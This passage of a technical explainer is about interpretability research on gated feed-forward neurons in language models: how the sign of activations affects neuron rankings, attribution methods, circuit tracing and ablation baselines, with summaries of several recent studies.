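The write length is the length of the neuron's write vector. The gradient is the rate at which a chosen output $F$, such as the score of the correct next token, rises as the neuron's activation $a$ rises. Four common rankings put these neurons in four different orders:

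| Ranking | Formula | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed activation | $a$ | 6 | −5 | 3 | −0.2 | A, C, D, B |
| Absolute activation | $\lvert a\rvert$ | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | A, B, C, D |
| Absolute activation times write length | $\lvert a\rvert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$ | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | B, C, A, D |
| Absolute attribution | $\lvert a\,\partial F/\partial a\rvert$ | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | B, C, D, A |

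The signed ranking puts B last, although B changes the residual stream more than any of the others. The absolute ranking moves B up to second. It still puts A first, although A's write vector is so short that multiplying it by 6 gives a vector only 3 units long. The next ranking multiplies the absolute activation by the write length, which gives the length of the vector that each neuron adds or subtracts, and it puts B first. The last ranking also includes the effect on the output. D rises to third despite its tiny activation, because the output is very sensitive to it.

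Flipping the signs of B's up weights and write vector leaves the model's function unchanged, as shown earlier, but B's activation becomes 5 and its gradient becomes 0.4. B moves from last to second in the signed order, which is now A, B, C, D. The other three orders stay the same.

A signed ranking of gated neurons depends on both the size of each activation and its sign, which is determined in part by the starting weights. Studying both ends of the list removes this problem, but the neurons furthest from zero at the two ends are the same ones that a ranking by absolute value puts first.

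The absolute ranking has a milder problem of the same kind. Dividing a neuron's up weights by 3 and multiplying its write vector by 3 also leaves the model's function unchanged. For A, this gives an activation of 2 and a write length of 1.5, and the absolute order changes to B, C, A, D. The vector that A adds is still 3 units long, so the ranking with write length stays the same. A neuron's scale is less arbitrary than its sign, because training methods that penalise large weights discourage very uneven scales.

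### What counts as active in studies of language neurons

Many studies of multilingual models rank neurons by how often they are active rather than by how strongly. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common score of this kind, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they measure the share of tokens in each language $k$ on which the neuron is active. They divide these shares by their sum to get $p'_k$, and compute

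$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

A low score means the neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. With seven languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores about 1.95, while one that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language scores 1.23. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens per language through each model and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They also required a neuron to be active fairly often in at least one language, which for Llama 2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

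Whether LAPE misses large negative activations depends on which number has to be positive. Tang and colleagues test the output of the activation function before the up value multiplies it. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) writes out the same condition for SiLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x) > 0$$

SiLU has the same sign as its input, so a neuron is active by this test whenever its gate is open. A neuron with a gate value of 3 and an up value of −5 has an activation of about −14.3 and still counts as active. LAPE therefore includes large negative activations and leaves out only the small ones that come from closed gates. It does not distinguish between adding the write vector and subtracting it, and reversing a neuron does not change the result.

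Other descriptions are more ambiguous. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the test to the "neuron activation", and *Neural FOXP2* (2026) applies it to the "post-activation value". Either term could mean the product of the activated gate and the up value. *Neural FOXP2* also warns that LAPE is "sensitive to the activation predicate", the rule for what counts as active.

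Testing the product would make LAPE depend on the sign convention, because reversing a neuron turns a share of $p$ into $1-p$. Suppose the product is positive on 90% of French tokens and on 10% of tokens in each of the six other languages. LAPE is then 1.39, and the neuron looks fairly specific to French. After the reversal, the product is positive on 10% of French tokens and 90% of the others. LAPE rises to 1.85, close to the maximum, so the same neuron looks general.

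#### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the on-off test with a comparison of distributions. For each neuron, it estimates how the values are distributed in each language and measures how much the distributions for two languages $k$ and $k'$ overlap:

$$S(k,k') = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

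The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups whose distributions overlap as little as possible, then selects the neurons with the least overlap. Changing the sign of every value mirrors both distributions and leaves their overlap the same, so this score needs no sign convention, even when applied to the product.

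The experiments used 100,000 tokens per language to choose neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The test replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, replacing the new method's neurons in Llama raised the loss in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing those chosen by LAPE. The difference was greatest for English, where replacing LAPE's neurons had no measurable effect, while replacing the new method's raised the loss by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3.

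Negative values probably explain only part of this improvement. The main experiments measure the gate after SiLU, where no value is below −0.28, and the method also uses differences between positive values, which LAPE ignores. However, the paper does report English neurons whose activations are in the negative range.

When the researchers used the product instead of the gate, the scores based on activation frequency became much less effective, while the overlap score remained highly selective. An arbitrary sign convention would produce this pattern. One could test this explanation by flipping the signs of a random half of the neurons and checking whether LAPE then selects different ones.

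### The sign of an activation and the sign of its effect

A neuron can add a long vector that has nothing to do with the output of interest. Attribution scores address this by multiplying the activation by the gradient:

$$\text{attribution} = a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

The gradient measures how a small change in the activation affects $F$, and multiplying by $a$ extends this to the whole distance from zero. The product estimates how much $F$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron, whereas removing the neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of passes.

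A positive attribution means that the neuron supports the output, and a negative one means that it opposes it. This depends on two signs:

| | Positive gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive activation | supports the output (A, 0.6) | opposes the output (C, −1.5) |
| Negative activation | opposes the output (D, −0.7) | supports the output (B, 2.0) |

Raising neuron B's activation would lower the output, but its activation is far below zero, so B raises the output. B ranks last by signed activation and first by signed attribution. Neuron C has a positive activation and ranks last by signed attribution.

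Unlike the sign of a gated neuron's activation, the sign of its attribution has a fixed meaning. The gradient is the dot product of the write vector with the gradient of $F$ in the residual stream:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = w_{\text{out}}\cdot\nabla F$$

Reversing a neuron changes the sign of $a$ and of $w_{\text{out}}$, so the two changes cancel in the attribution.

#### When a gradient gives the wrong sign

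Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, use activation times gradient to find neurons involved in cultural knowledge. For feed-forward layers, they apply the formula to the outputs of the gate projection, which are gate values in the terms used here. If $g$ is the gate value, the ratio of this score to the attribution of the full activation is

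$$\frac{g\,\partial F/\partial g}{a\,\partial F/\partial a} = 1 + g\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

At a gate value of 3, the ratio is 1.14, so the two scores are close. Below −1.28, the gate value at which SiLU reaches its minimum, the ratio is negative and the scores have opposite signs.

For example, a neuron with a gate value of −3 and an up value of 5 has an activation of −0.71. If $F$ rises by 1 for each unit of activation, the neuron lowers $F$ by 0.71. But SiLU slopes slightly downwards at −3, so the gradient with respect to the gate value is about −0.44. Multiplying it by −3 gives a score of +1.32, and the neuron seems to support the output that it opposes. The error comes from extending the slope at −3 to zero, although the curve turns upwards on the way.

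Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual value:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,ka/m}$$

If only this neuron's value changes, the result approaches $F(a)-F(0)$ as the number of steps $m$ grows, which is exactly the effect of setting the neuron to zero. In the example above, integrating over the gate value would give −0.71.

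Integrated gradients also help when an output has almost reached its limit. If a token's probability depends on a neuron's activation $a$ as $1/(1+e^{2a})$, the probability is 0.99995 at an activation of −5 and would be 0.5 without the neuron. The curve is almost flat at −5, so activation times gradient gives only 0.0005. Integrated gradients give about 0.42 with 16 steps and approach 0.5 as the number of steps grows. Each step requires one backward pass.

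#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units before it. At the write step of a feed-forward layer, the basic rule gives neuron $i$ the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the neuron's write vector and $R_j$ is the relevance of that entry of the layer's output. Implementations usually add a small constant to $z_j$ to avoid dividing by zero.

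Suppose that three neurons contribute 6, −5 and 3 to an entry with a relevance of 2. The total is 4, so their relevances are 3, −2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2. The sign depends on the contribution $a_i w_{ij}$ and not on the activation alone, so flipping the signs of both $a_i$ and $w_{ij}$ leaves the relevance unchanged. However, the rule can become unstable when contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel. If the three contributions were 6, −5 and −0.9, the total would be 0.1 and the first neuron would receive a relevance of 120.

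### Averages that cancel and maximums that hide

The scores above describe one neuron at one token. Ranking neurons for a whole task requires combining these scores across many tokens and examples, which can discard the sign even if each score handles it correctly.

When a ranking averages signed activations, positive and negative values can cancel. A neuron with an activation of 5 on half of the tokens and −5 on the other half has an average absolute activation of 5, but its signed average is zero, the same as for a neuron that never responds. Tang and colleagues tried a version of LAPE that used average activation values instead of frequencies, and found that removing the selected neurons also affected other languages. Negative averages also don't fit naturally into an entropy calculation, which requires shares of zero or more.

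Signed attributions can cancel in the same way. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) average activation times gradient over a task's training examples and keep the 0.5% of neurons with the highest averages. They tested seven models on seven tasks in law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and translation. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the score in 48 of the 49 model-task pairs, usually to almost nothing. Qwen3-14B's score on the mathematics test GSM8K dropped from 86.35% to 0.23%, but only to 84.69% when they set the same number of random neurons to zero.

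The neurons at the top of this ranking by signed average attribution clearly matter. But a neuron with an attribution of 2 on half of the questions and −2 on the rest averages zero and would not be selected, even though it affects every answer. The ranking also leaves out neurons that consistently oppose the correct answer. A signed average is suitable for judging whether removing a neuron would do harm overall, but averaging the absolute attributions is better for finding neurons with large effects on individual questions.

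Yamamoto and colleagues take a neuron's maximum attribution over all token positions rather than the average, because cultural content may appear in only a few words of a question. Suppose a neuron's attributions at five positions are 0.3, 0.1, −2.0, −0.4 and 0.2. The maximum, 0.3, suggests that the neuron weakly supports the answer. The sum, −1.8, estimates the neuron's effect across the whole text and indicates that it clearly works against the answer. The sum would also match their later test of a neuron's importance more closely, because that test removes the neuron from the whole text.

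A single score per neuron can obscure how much the neuron's effect varies between questions. They found that the top-ranked neuron in Gemma 3 12B, an attention neuron, had a positive score on only 29% of the questions that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.5. On the rest, its maximum score across positions was zero or negative, so it did not support the correct answer at any position. Its top rank must come from large scores on a minority of questions.

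Taking the attribution furthest from zero at any position, with its sign, keeps the opposing effects. In the example with five positions, this gives −2.0. Recording separate totals for the positive and negative attributions would preserve more information but require two numbers per neuron.

### Comparisons between rankings

Researchers usually compare rankings by removing each ranking's top neurons and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Several recent studies have done this, but few isolate the effect of the activations' sign.

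#### Magnitude in an ungated model

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 large that represent hate speech. Their method averages the model's internal vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences and feeds the result back into the model. It then removes each neuron in turn and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of hateful words. Because of the absolute values, a neuron that promotes these words can receive the same score as one that suppresses them.

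They compared this with simpler rankings by removing ten neurons and checking the probability that the model gave to the true last word of ten hateful sentences:

| Ranking | Average probability after removal |
|---|---|
| Write length | 0.987 |
| Absolute activation times write length | 0.396 |
| Change in log-probability for one sentence | 0.100 |
| Absolute activation | 0.007 |
| NEAT | 0.000005 |

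Absolute activation did much better than write length and, surprisingly, better than the product of the two. The longest added vector is therefore not always the most important, although ten neurons and ten sentences are too few for a firm conclusion.

These results concern only the magnitude of activations. GPT-2's neurons are ungated and their activations barely go below zero, so the neurons with the highest absolute activations also have the highest signed activations. A gated model could give quite different results.

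#### Frequency, mean activation and write direction

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, studied two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They point out that a strongly activated neuron may inhibit the correct answer. Their own score starts from a neuron's direct effect on the answer:

$$c = a\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot u_y)$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct answer $y$. A negative activation with a write vector pointing away from the answer gives a positive score. They then disrupt the attention heads that matter most for the task, measure how much $c$ falls, and count any rise as zero. The final score is an average of these falls.

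The table shows the drop in performance, in percent, after removing the top 1% of neurons. The figures are averages across tasks that involve answering questions about images, reading text in images, writing captions and matching images with text.

| Ranking | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Entropy of activation frequency | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Activation frequency | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Mean activation | 8.9 | 12.0 |
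| Their score without attention heads | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Their full score | 18.4 | 21.9 |

The full score did about twice as well as the best ranking by activation. Most of this improvement seems to come from the attention heads rather than from the score's use of sign and direction, because the version without attention heads did worse than mean activation in both models.

Gradients also did better than activation statistics on the one task where Wang and colleagues compared them, answering questions about images. A gradient-based ranking reduced performance by 20.8% in LLaVA and 24.5% in Qwen, compared with 6.8% and 22.1% for mean activation. The comparison again combines two advantages of gradients, which account for both the sign of an effect and its relevance to the task.

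Yamamoto and colleagues report a larger contrast on cultural knowledge. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the neurons selected by their attribution method reduced accuracy on questions about everyday life in different countries from 64.2% to 37.9%, while removing random neurons left it at 63.6%. Removing neurons chosen by LAPE, or by a version adapted to culture, had a negligible effect. They argue that scores based on activation frequency miss the information in negative activations, but also note that not every token reflects culture. The comparison does not separate these two explanations.

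#### Finding what a model can do without

A ranking can also be wrong about which units are unimportant. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested this by removing the lowest-ranked units first. They use "neuron" for a row of any weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward layers. A gated neuron thus has one row in the gate projection and another in the up projection, and setting either row to zero silences it. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B, which was 16.5 before any removal:

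| Ranking | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 10% removed | Lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 993 | 11,400 | 548,000 |
| Average size of weights | 13,100 | 74,700 | 364,000 |
| Weights times input size | 844 | 18,300 | 359,000 |
| Mean absolute activation | 430 | 2,180 | 93,800 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 39.7 | 603 |
| LRP | 21.1 | 29.3 | 288 |

Mean absolute activation did better than random selection but far worse than either attribution method. The gap was smaller at the top of the ranking. Removing the top 5% by mean absolute activation raised perplexity to 298,000, compared with 260,000 for integrated gradients and 387,000 for LRP, and the model no longer works at any of these levels. Rows with large values were therefore important as a group, but many rows with small values were important too.

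Two features of the test put absolute activation at a disadvantage. First, the ranking uses the absolute gate value for rows in the gate projection, so a neuron with a gate value of −10 on most texts gets a high score even though its gate is shut and it adds almost nothing. Second, the ranking compares rows from different kinds of matrices, whose outputs may have very different typical sizes. Using the absolute value of the full activation, and only within feed-forward layers, would avoid both problems.

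Eswar and colleagues also found that a ranking can be reproducible without being correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking rows by mean absolute activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128, with a correlation of 0.994. The correlation for LRP was only 0.913, yet LRP was much better at finding rows that the model could do without. None of the seven rankings in this study uses signed activations, so the study tests how well magnitude works but not how much worse a ranking becomes when it ignores negative values.

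#### Neurons that oppose the correct answer

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines both ends of a signed attribution ranking. It calls a neuron "good" if it raises the probability of the correct answer and "bad" if it lowers it. A bad neuron can have a positive activation, like C in the example, and a good one can have a negative activation, like B.

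They use multiple-choice questions with four options and define $F$ as the probability of the correct one. Each question appears three times with the options in a different order, to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. They compute integrated gradients with 16 steps, add up the results, and exclude neurons that rank among the top 5,000 for one question and the bottom 5,000 for another. From the rest, they select 100 good and 100 bad neurons, using only five questions per task.

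To test the selection, they either set neurons to zero or double their activations. Doubling works for both signs, because it turns 3 into 6 and −5 into −10. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over four language tasks:

| Model | Aim | Changing good neurons | Changing bad neurons | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | lower accuracy | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
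| Llama 2 7B | raise accuracy | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | lower accuracy | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | raise accuracy | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | lower accuracy | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | raise accuracy | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |

Changing the bad neurons often had about as large an effect as changing the good ones. A ranking that keeps only the highest attributions, like the one Onami and colleagues use, would leave out the bad neurons, while a ranking by absolute attribution would include them.

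The advantage of changing both groups is less certain. Li and colleagues tried mixtures of 100 good and bad neurons, varying the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and report the best result for each case. Because this range includes each group alone, the best mixture could hardly do worse than either.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also changed the 100 neurons with the highest activation values. This had almost no effect on any task, much like changing random neurons. The result fits the evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its relevance to a particular task. Li and colleagues did not test the neurons with the most negative activations as a separate group, so the result does not show what effect changing those neurons would have had.

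A direct test of sign would compare the damage from removing equal numbers of neurons with large positive and large negative activations in a gated model, matched for the length of the vector they add. If the damage were equal, ranking neurons by signed activation would miss half of the important ones. None of these studies made this comparison.

### Magnitude as a first filter

Attribution generally ranks neurons better than magnitude does, but it requires a backward pass and a particular output to explain. Absolute activation requires only a single forward pass and applies to any output. It can be a reasonable choice for a researcher who only wants to reduce hundreds of thousands of neurons to a shorter list.

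There is also a mathematical reason to start with magnitude, provided that the score includes the write length. Because the gradient is the dot product of the write vector with $\nabla F$, the attribution has an upper limit:

$$\left\lvert a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right\rvert \le \lvert a\rvert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla F\rVert$$

The last factor is the same for every neuron in a layer at a given token, so a neuron that adds a short vector cannot have a large attribution, whatever the output or the sign of its activation. Adding a long vector does not guarantee a large attribution, and the attribution can even be zero.

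In the four-neuron example, D's gradient of 3.5 and write length of 2 mean that $\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ is at least 1.75. If it is exactly 1.75, the upper limits on the attributions of A, B, C and D are 5.25, 8.75, 6.3 and 0.7. A filter that kept the three longest vectors would drop D, whose attribution of 0.7 is slightly larger than A's. The mistake is small because D's attribution is at its limit. Such mistakes can add up if a filter drops thousands of neurons whose effects all have the same sign.

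A filter based on distance from zero also keeps neurons that never change. One with an activation of −5 on every token acts like a fixed bias and cannot explain why the model treats two texts differently. Subtracting the neuron's average first gives

$$\lvert a-\bar a\rvert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$$

which is zero for this neuron and large for one that varies widely. Reversing a neuron changes the sign of both $a$ and $\bar a$, so this score doesn't depend on the sign convention either.

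Activation-sparsity methods use magnitude to make models faster. SiLU and GELU produce few of the exact zeros that save computation with ReLU, so these methods create them by setting a threshold $t$:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \lvert a\rvert \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One can choose the threshold $t$ from sample text so that, for example, half of the activations fall below it. The absolute value is essential in a gated model. With $t = 1$, the rule removes only D from the example and changes the layer's output by a vector of length 0.4. A rule that kept only activations above +1 would also remove B and change the output by a vector of length 4.6 to 5.4.

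The threshold can also apply to the output of SiLU, before the model computes the up value. This saves more work because the model can skip the up projection for the neurons it drops, but it ignores the up value and so can remove neurons with large activations. For example, with a gate value of −1 and an up value of −21, SiLU gives −0.27 and the full activation would be 5.7, yet a threshold of 0.3 would remove the neuron. Any threshold above 0.28 removes every neuron whose gate value is negative. Kong and colleagues found that removing these negative values from just 1% of neurons, chosen for their unusual distributions, can severely damage a model's grammar. A threshold on the gate output should therefore be tested on grammar as well as perplexity.

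## Tracing circuits and altering neurons that are active below zero

Ranking neurons by their effect on an output doesn't show how they work together. To trace a circuit, researchers look for the small set of units that produces one behaviour and the connections between them, then alter the units to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Negative activations complicate both steps. Raising an activation of −5 toward zero weakens the neuron's effect, and setting it to zero can be a larger change than it appears.

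### Circuits made of neurons

Most recent work traces circuits through sparse autoencoders because researchers believe individual neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

Earlier studies traced circuits using the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector, which is the weighted sum of all the write vectors. Like the entries of the residual stream, these have no special meaning individually. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down projection, which are the numbers that multiply the write vectors. Circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of equal quality made of output entries.

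They measured quality on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. In the test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and computed

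$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when they replace all the neurons. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and leaving everything else intact. The same formula should then give a value near 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

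About 200 neurons were enough to come close to the ideal on both tests, although the abstract puts the number at roughly 100. The neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features, and neurons require no extra training. Neuron circuits in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models were also small and competitive with those from autoencoders.

#### A gradient that keeps the right sign

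The other disadvantage for neurons came from the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. Switching to a method called RelP closed the gap. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients used in the comparison needed ten.

RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation $v$ between two sentences by a modified gradient:

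$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ is its partner with the other grammatical number. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on $x$ but holds constant the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation, and the sigmoid inside SiLU.

Freezing the sigmoid corrects the sign error that can occur with activation times gradient when a gate is closed. In the earlier example, with a gate value of −3 and an up value of 5, the ordinary gradient gave the gate value a score of +1.32, although the neuron's actual effect on the output was −0.71. If the sigmoid stays fixed at 0.047, the slope is 0.047 × 5, or about 0.24. Multiplying this slope by the gate value of −3 gives the correct −0.71.

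The same calculation for the up value also gives −0.71, so adding the two scores would count the neuron's effect twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies its two values. The gate value and the up value then each get a score of about −0.36, and the two scores add up to the neuron's effect.

#### Connections into a negative neuron

To find connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and estimated how much each source neuron $s$ contributes to the activation of a later target neuron $t$. They then converted this contribution into an effect on the output:

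$$\text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } v_t}{v_t}\times \text{attribution of } t$$

Suppose the target has an activation of −5 and an attribution of 2, so it supports the output by subtracting its write vector. A source that contributes −2 to this activation helps the output by pushing the target further below zero, and its flow is (−2/−5) × 2 = 0.8. A source that contributes +1 has a flow of −0.4. Without the division by the target's activation, $v_t$, the helpful source would look as if it inhibited the target.

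They kept the connections with the largest flows in absolute value. About 100,000 connections preserved more than 80% of the model's performance on the agreement task, so even a sparse circuit is much too large to read in full.

### Negative neurons in the traced circuits

Arora and colleagues select neurons by attribution, regardless of the sign of their activation, so a neuron with an activation of −5 enters the circuit if its attribution is large enough. In their main case study, the stated rule is to keep neurons whose attribution is at least 0.5% of the output measure, which would exclude neurons that oppose the output. But their other case studies, which follow the same method, list several neurons with negative attributions. One that responds to Korean grammar has an average attribution of −2.44% on Arabic prompts. In practice, they seem to have applied the threshold to the absolute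 value of the attribution.

To describe the neurons, they used Choi and colleagues' two descriptions per neuron and added a plus or minus label to each neuron's number. They never formally defined the labels, but their discussion of neurons that fire "positively" and "negatively" suggests that the labels give the sign of the activation.

In the agreement circuit, a neuron's negative activations are sometimes easier to interpret than its positive ones. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive activations follow a less clear pattern, occurring mostly on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Another neuron, in layer 29, responds before forms of "to be" in several languages, but its activation is negative before the English "'m" and positive before the Dutch "zijn". Describing it as a neuron that "responds before forms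 of 'to be'" omits that it writes opposite vectors in the two cases.

#### From Dallas to Austin

For their main case study, which follows an earlier experiment on a different model, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They attributed the sum of the five highest token scores to individual neurons. This sum is a somewhat loose target, because a neuron that raises all five scores equally gets credit even though it doesn't change their order.

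For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand:

| Group | Neurons | With a minus label |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 4 |
| State | 6 | 4 |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 |
| Texas | 2 | 1 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 3 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 13 |

Judging by their labels, 13 of the 23 neurons appear to contribute to the circuit through negative activations. If so, a method that read only positive activations would miss more than half of the circuit. This proportion is close to the half expected from the symmetry of gated neurons, although 23 hand-picked neurons are too few to measure it accurately.

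Arora and colleagues steered each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a constant $\alpha$ between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

Another experiment steered only one neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23. This neuron has a minus label, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

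Multiplying a neuron's activation is a convenient way to steer a model because it works the same way for positive and negative activations. A multiplier of 2 doubles the neuron's effect, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Setting a neuron that is normally active below zero to a large positive value to "turn it on" would instead push the residual stream opposite to the direction the neuron normally writes.

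#### One neuron with two roles

Arora and colleagues' study of addition shows why it can help to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They asked the model for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They scored each neuron by the probability that a random sum with a given last digit has a higher attribution than a random sum without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

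The highest-scoring neuron for answers ending in 1 has a minus label and a score of 0.999. The highest-scoring neuron has a minus label for seven of the ten final digits, which is again within the range expected if the signs were random.

One neuron in the last layer appears in the list for answers ending in 5 under both signs:

| Sign | Average attribution, answers ending in 5 | Average attribution, other answers |
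|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| Negative | 0.00% | −0.61% |

This neuron supports the output when the answer ends in 5 and the neuron's activation is positive. On other sums it mostly opposes the output, and its activation is negative. Someone who kept only the positive activations would miss this opposition, which is slightly larger than the support.

### One-sided and two-sided features

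A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It computes the features

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and reconstructs $x$ by adding up the directions in proportion to these features. ReLU is the traditional choice, though newer designs vary. With ReLU, no feature can be negative, so each learned direction can be added but never subtracted.

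Choi and colleagues' neuron handles both west and east by adding or subtracting one write vector, and it needs two descriptions. An autoencoder with ReLU would need two features with opposite directions, each with only one description. A higher value of either feature always means more of that feature, and no equivalent autoencoder has negative feature values in place of the positive ones.

Pairs of opposite features complicate comparisons of circuit size. On a single text, a pair takes one unit in either system, because only one of the two features is active. Across a set of texts that includes both opposites, the autoencoder needs two units, while a single gated neuron might be enough.

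An autoencoder can also be made two-sided by replacing ReLU with a rule that keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. With values of 6, −5, 3 and −0.2 and $k = 2$, this rule keeps 6 and −5, while a rule that selects the highest values keeps 6 and 3. A pair of opposites can then share one feature, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the two sides of a feature are related. Avrahamy and colleagues found a neuron with unrelated sides, one for mathematical signs and the other for delays.

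### What to put in a neuron's place

Every ablation test requires a replacement value, and the choice matters a great deal for a neuron whose activation is usually below zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −5 on one text and an average activation of −4 over all texts, and a token's score falls by 0.4 for each unit that the activation rises.

| Intervention | New activation | Change in activation | Change in the token's score |
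|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | +5 | −2.0 |
| Set to the average | −4 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Double | −10 | −5 | +2.0 |
| Reverse the sign | 5 | +10 | −4.0 |
| Add 3 | −2 | +3 | −1.2 |

The neuron looks five times as important when it is set to zero as when it is replaced with its average. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. Most of the neuron's output is a constant −4 that acts like a bias. Setting the neuron to zero removes both this bias and the part specific to this text, while using the average removes only the specific part.

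Reversing the signs of the up weights and the write vector gives an equivalent model in which the activation is 5 and the average is 4. The first four interventions still change the token's score by the same amounts. Adding 3, however, now gives an activation of 8 and raises the score by 1.2, the opposite of its effect in the original model. Steering by adding a fixed positive number therefore strengthens some gated neurons and weakens others, depending on which of the two equivalent sign choices training produced for each neuron.

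Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons with a large constant output from their circuits because these neurons were active on every dataset and at many token positions. Seven of the 12 still appear in the results of another experiment, in which the model fills in a user's gender in a biography. Each of the seven has an average attribution between 3% and 14% of the output measure, and five have minus labels. These attributions use zero as the baseline. If the neurons' activations are as steady as they seem, using their average activation as the baseline would make most of this apparent importance disappear.

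In the agreement experiments, neuron activations formed the smallest circuits and RelP did better than integrated gradients, whether the researchers replaced the remaining neurons with averages or with zeros. The choice of replacement can still greatly change the apparent importance of a single neuron.

#### Averages and peaks

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared four kinds of replacement for a neuron's activation: zero, the neuron's average, its most common value (which they call its peak), and values taken from unrelated inputs (resampling). They expected ablation to do damage both by removing information and by pushing the rest of the model into unfamiliar states. A replacement close to the neuron's usual value should reduce the second kind of damage.

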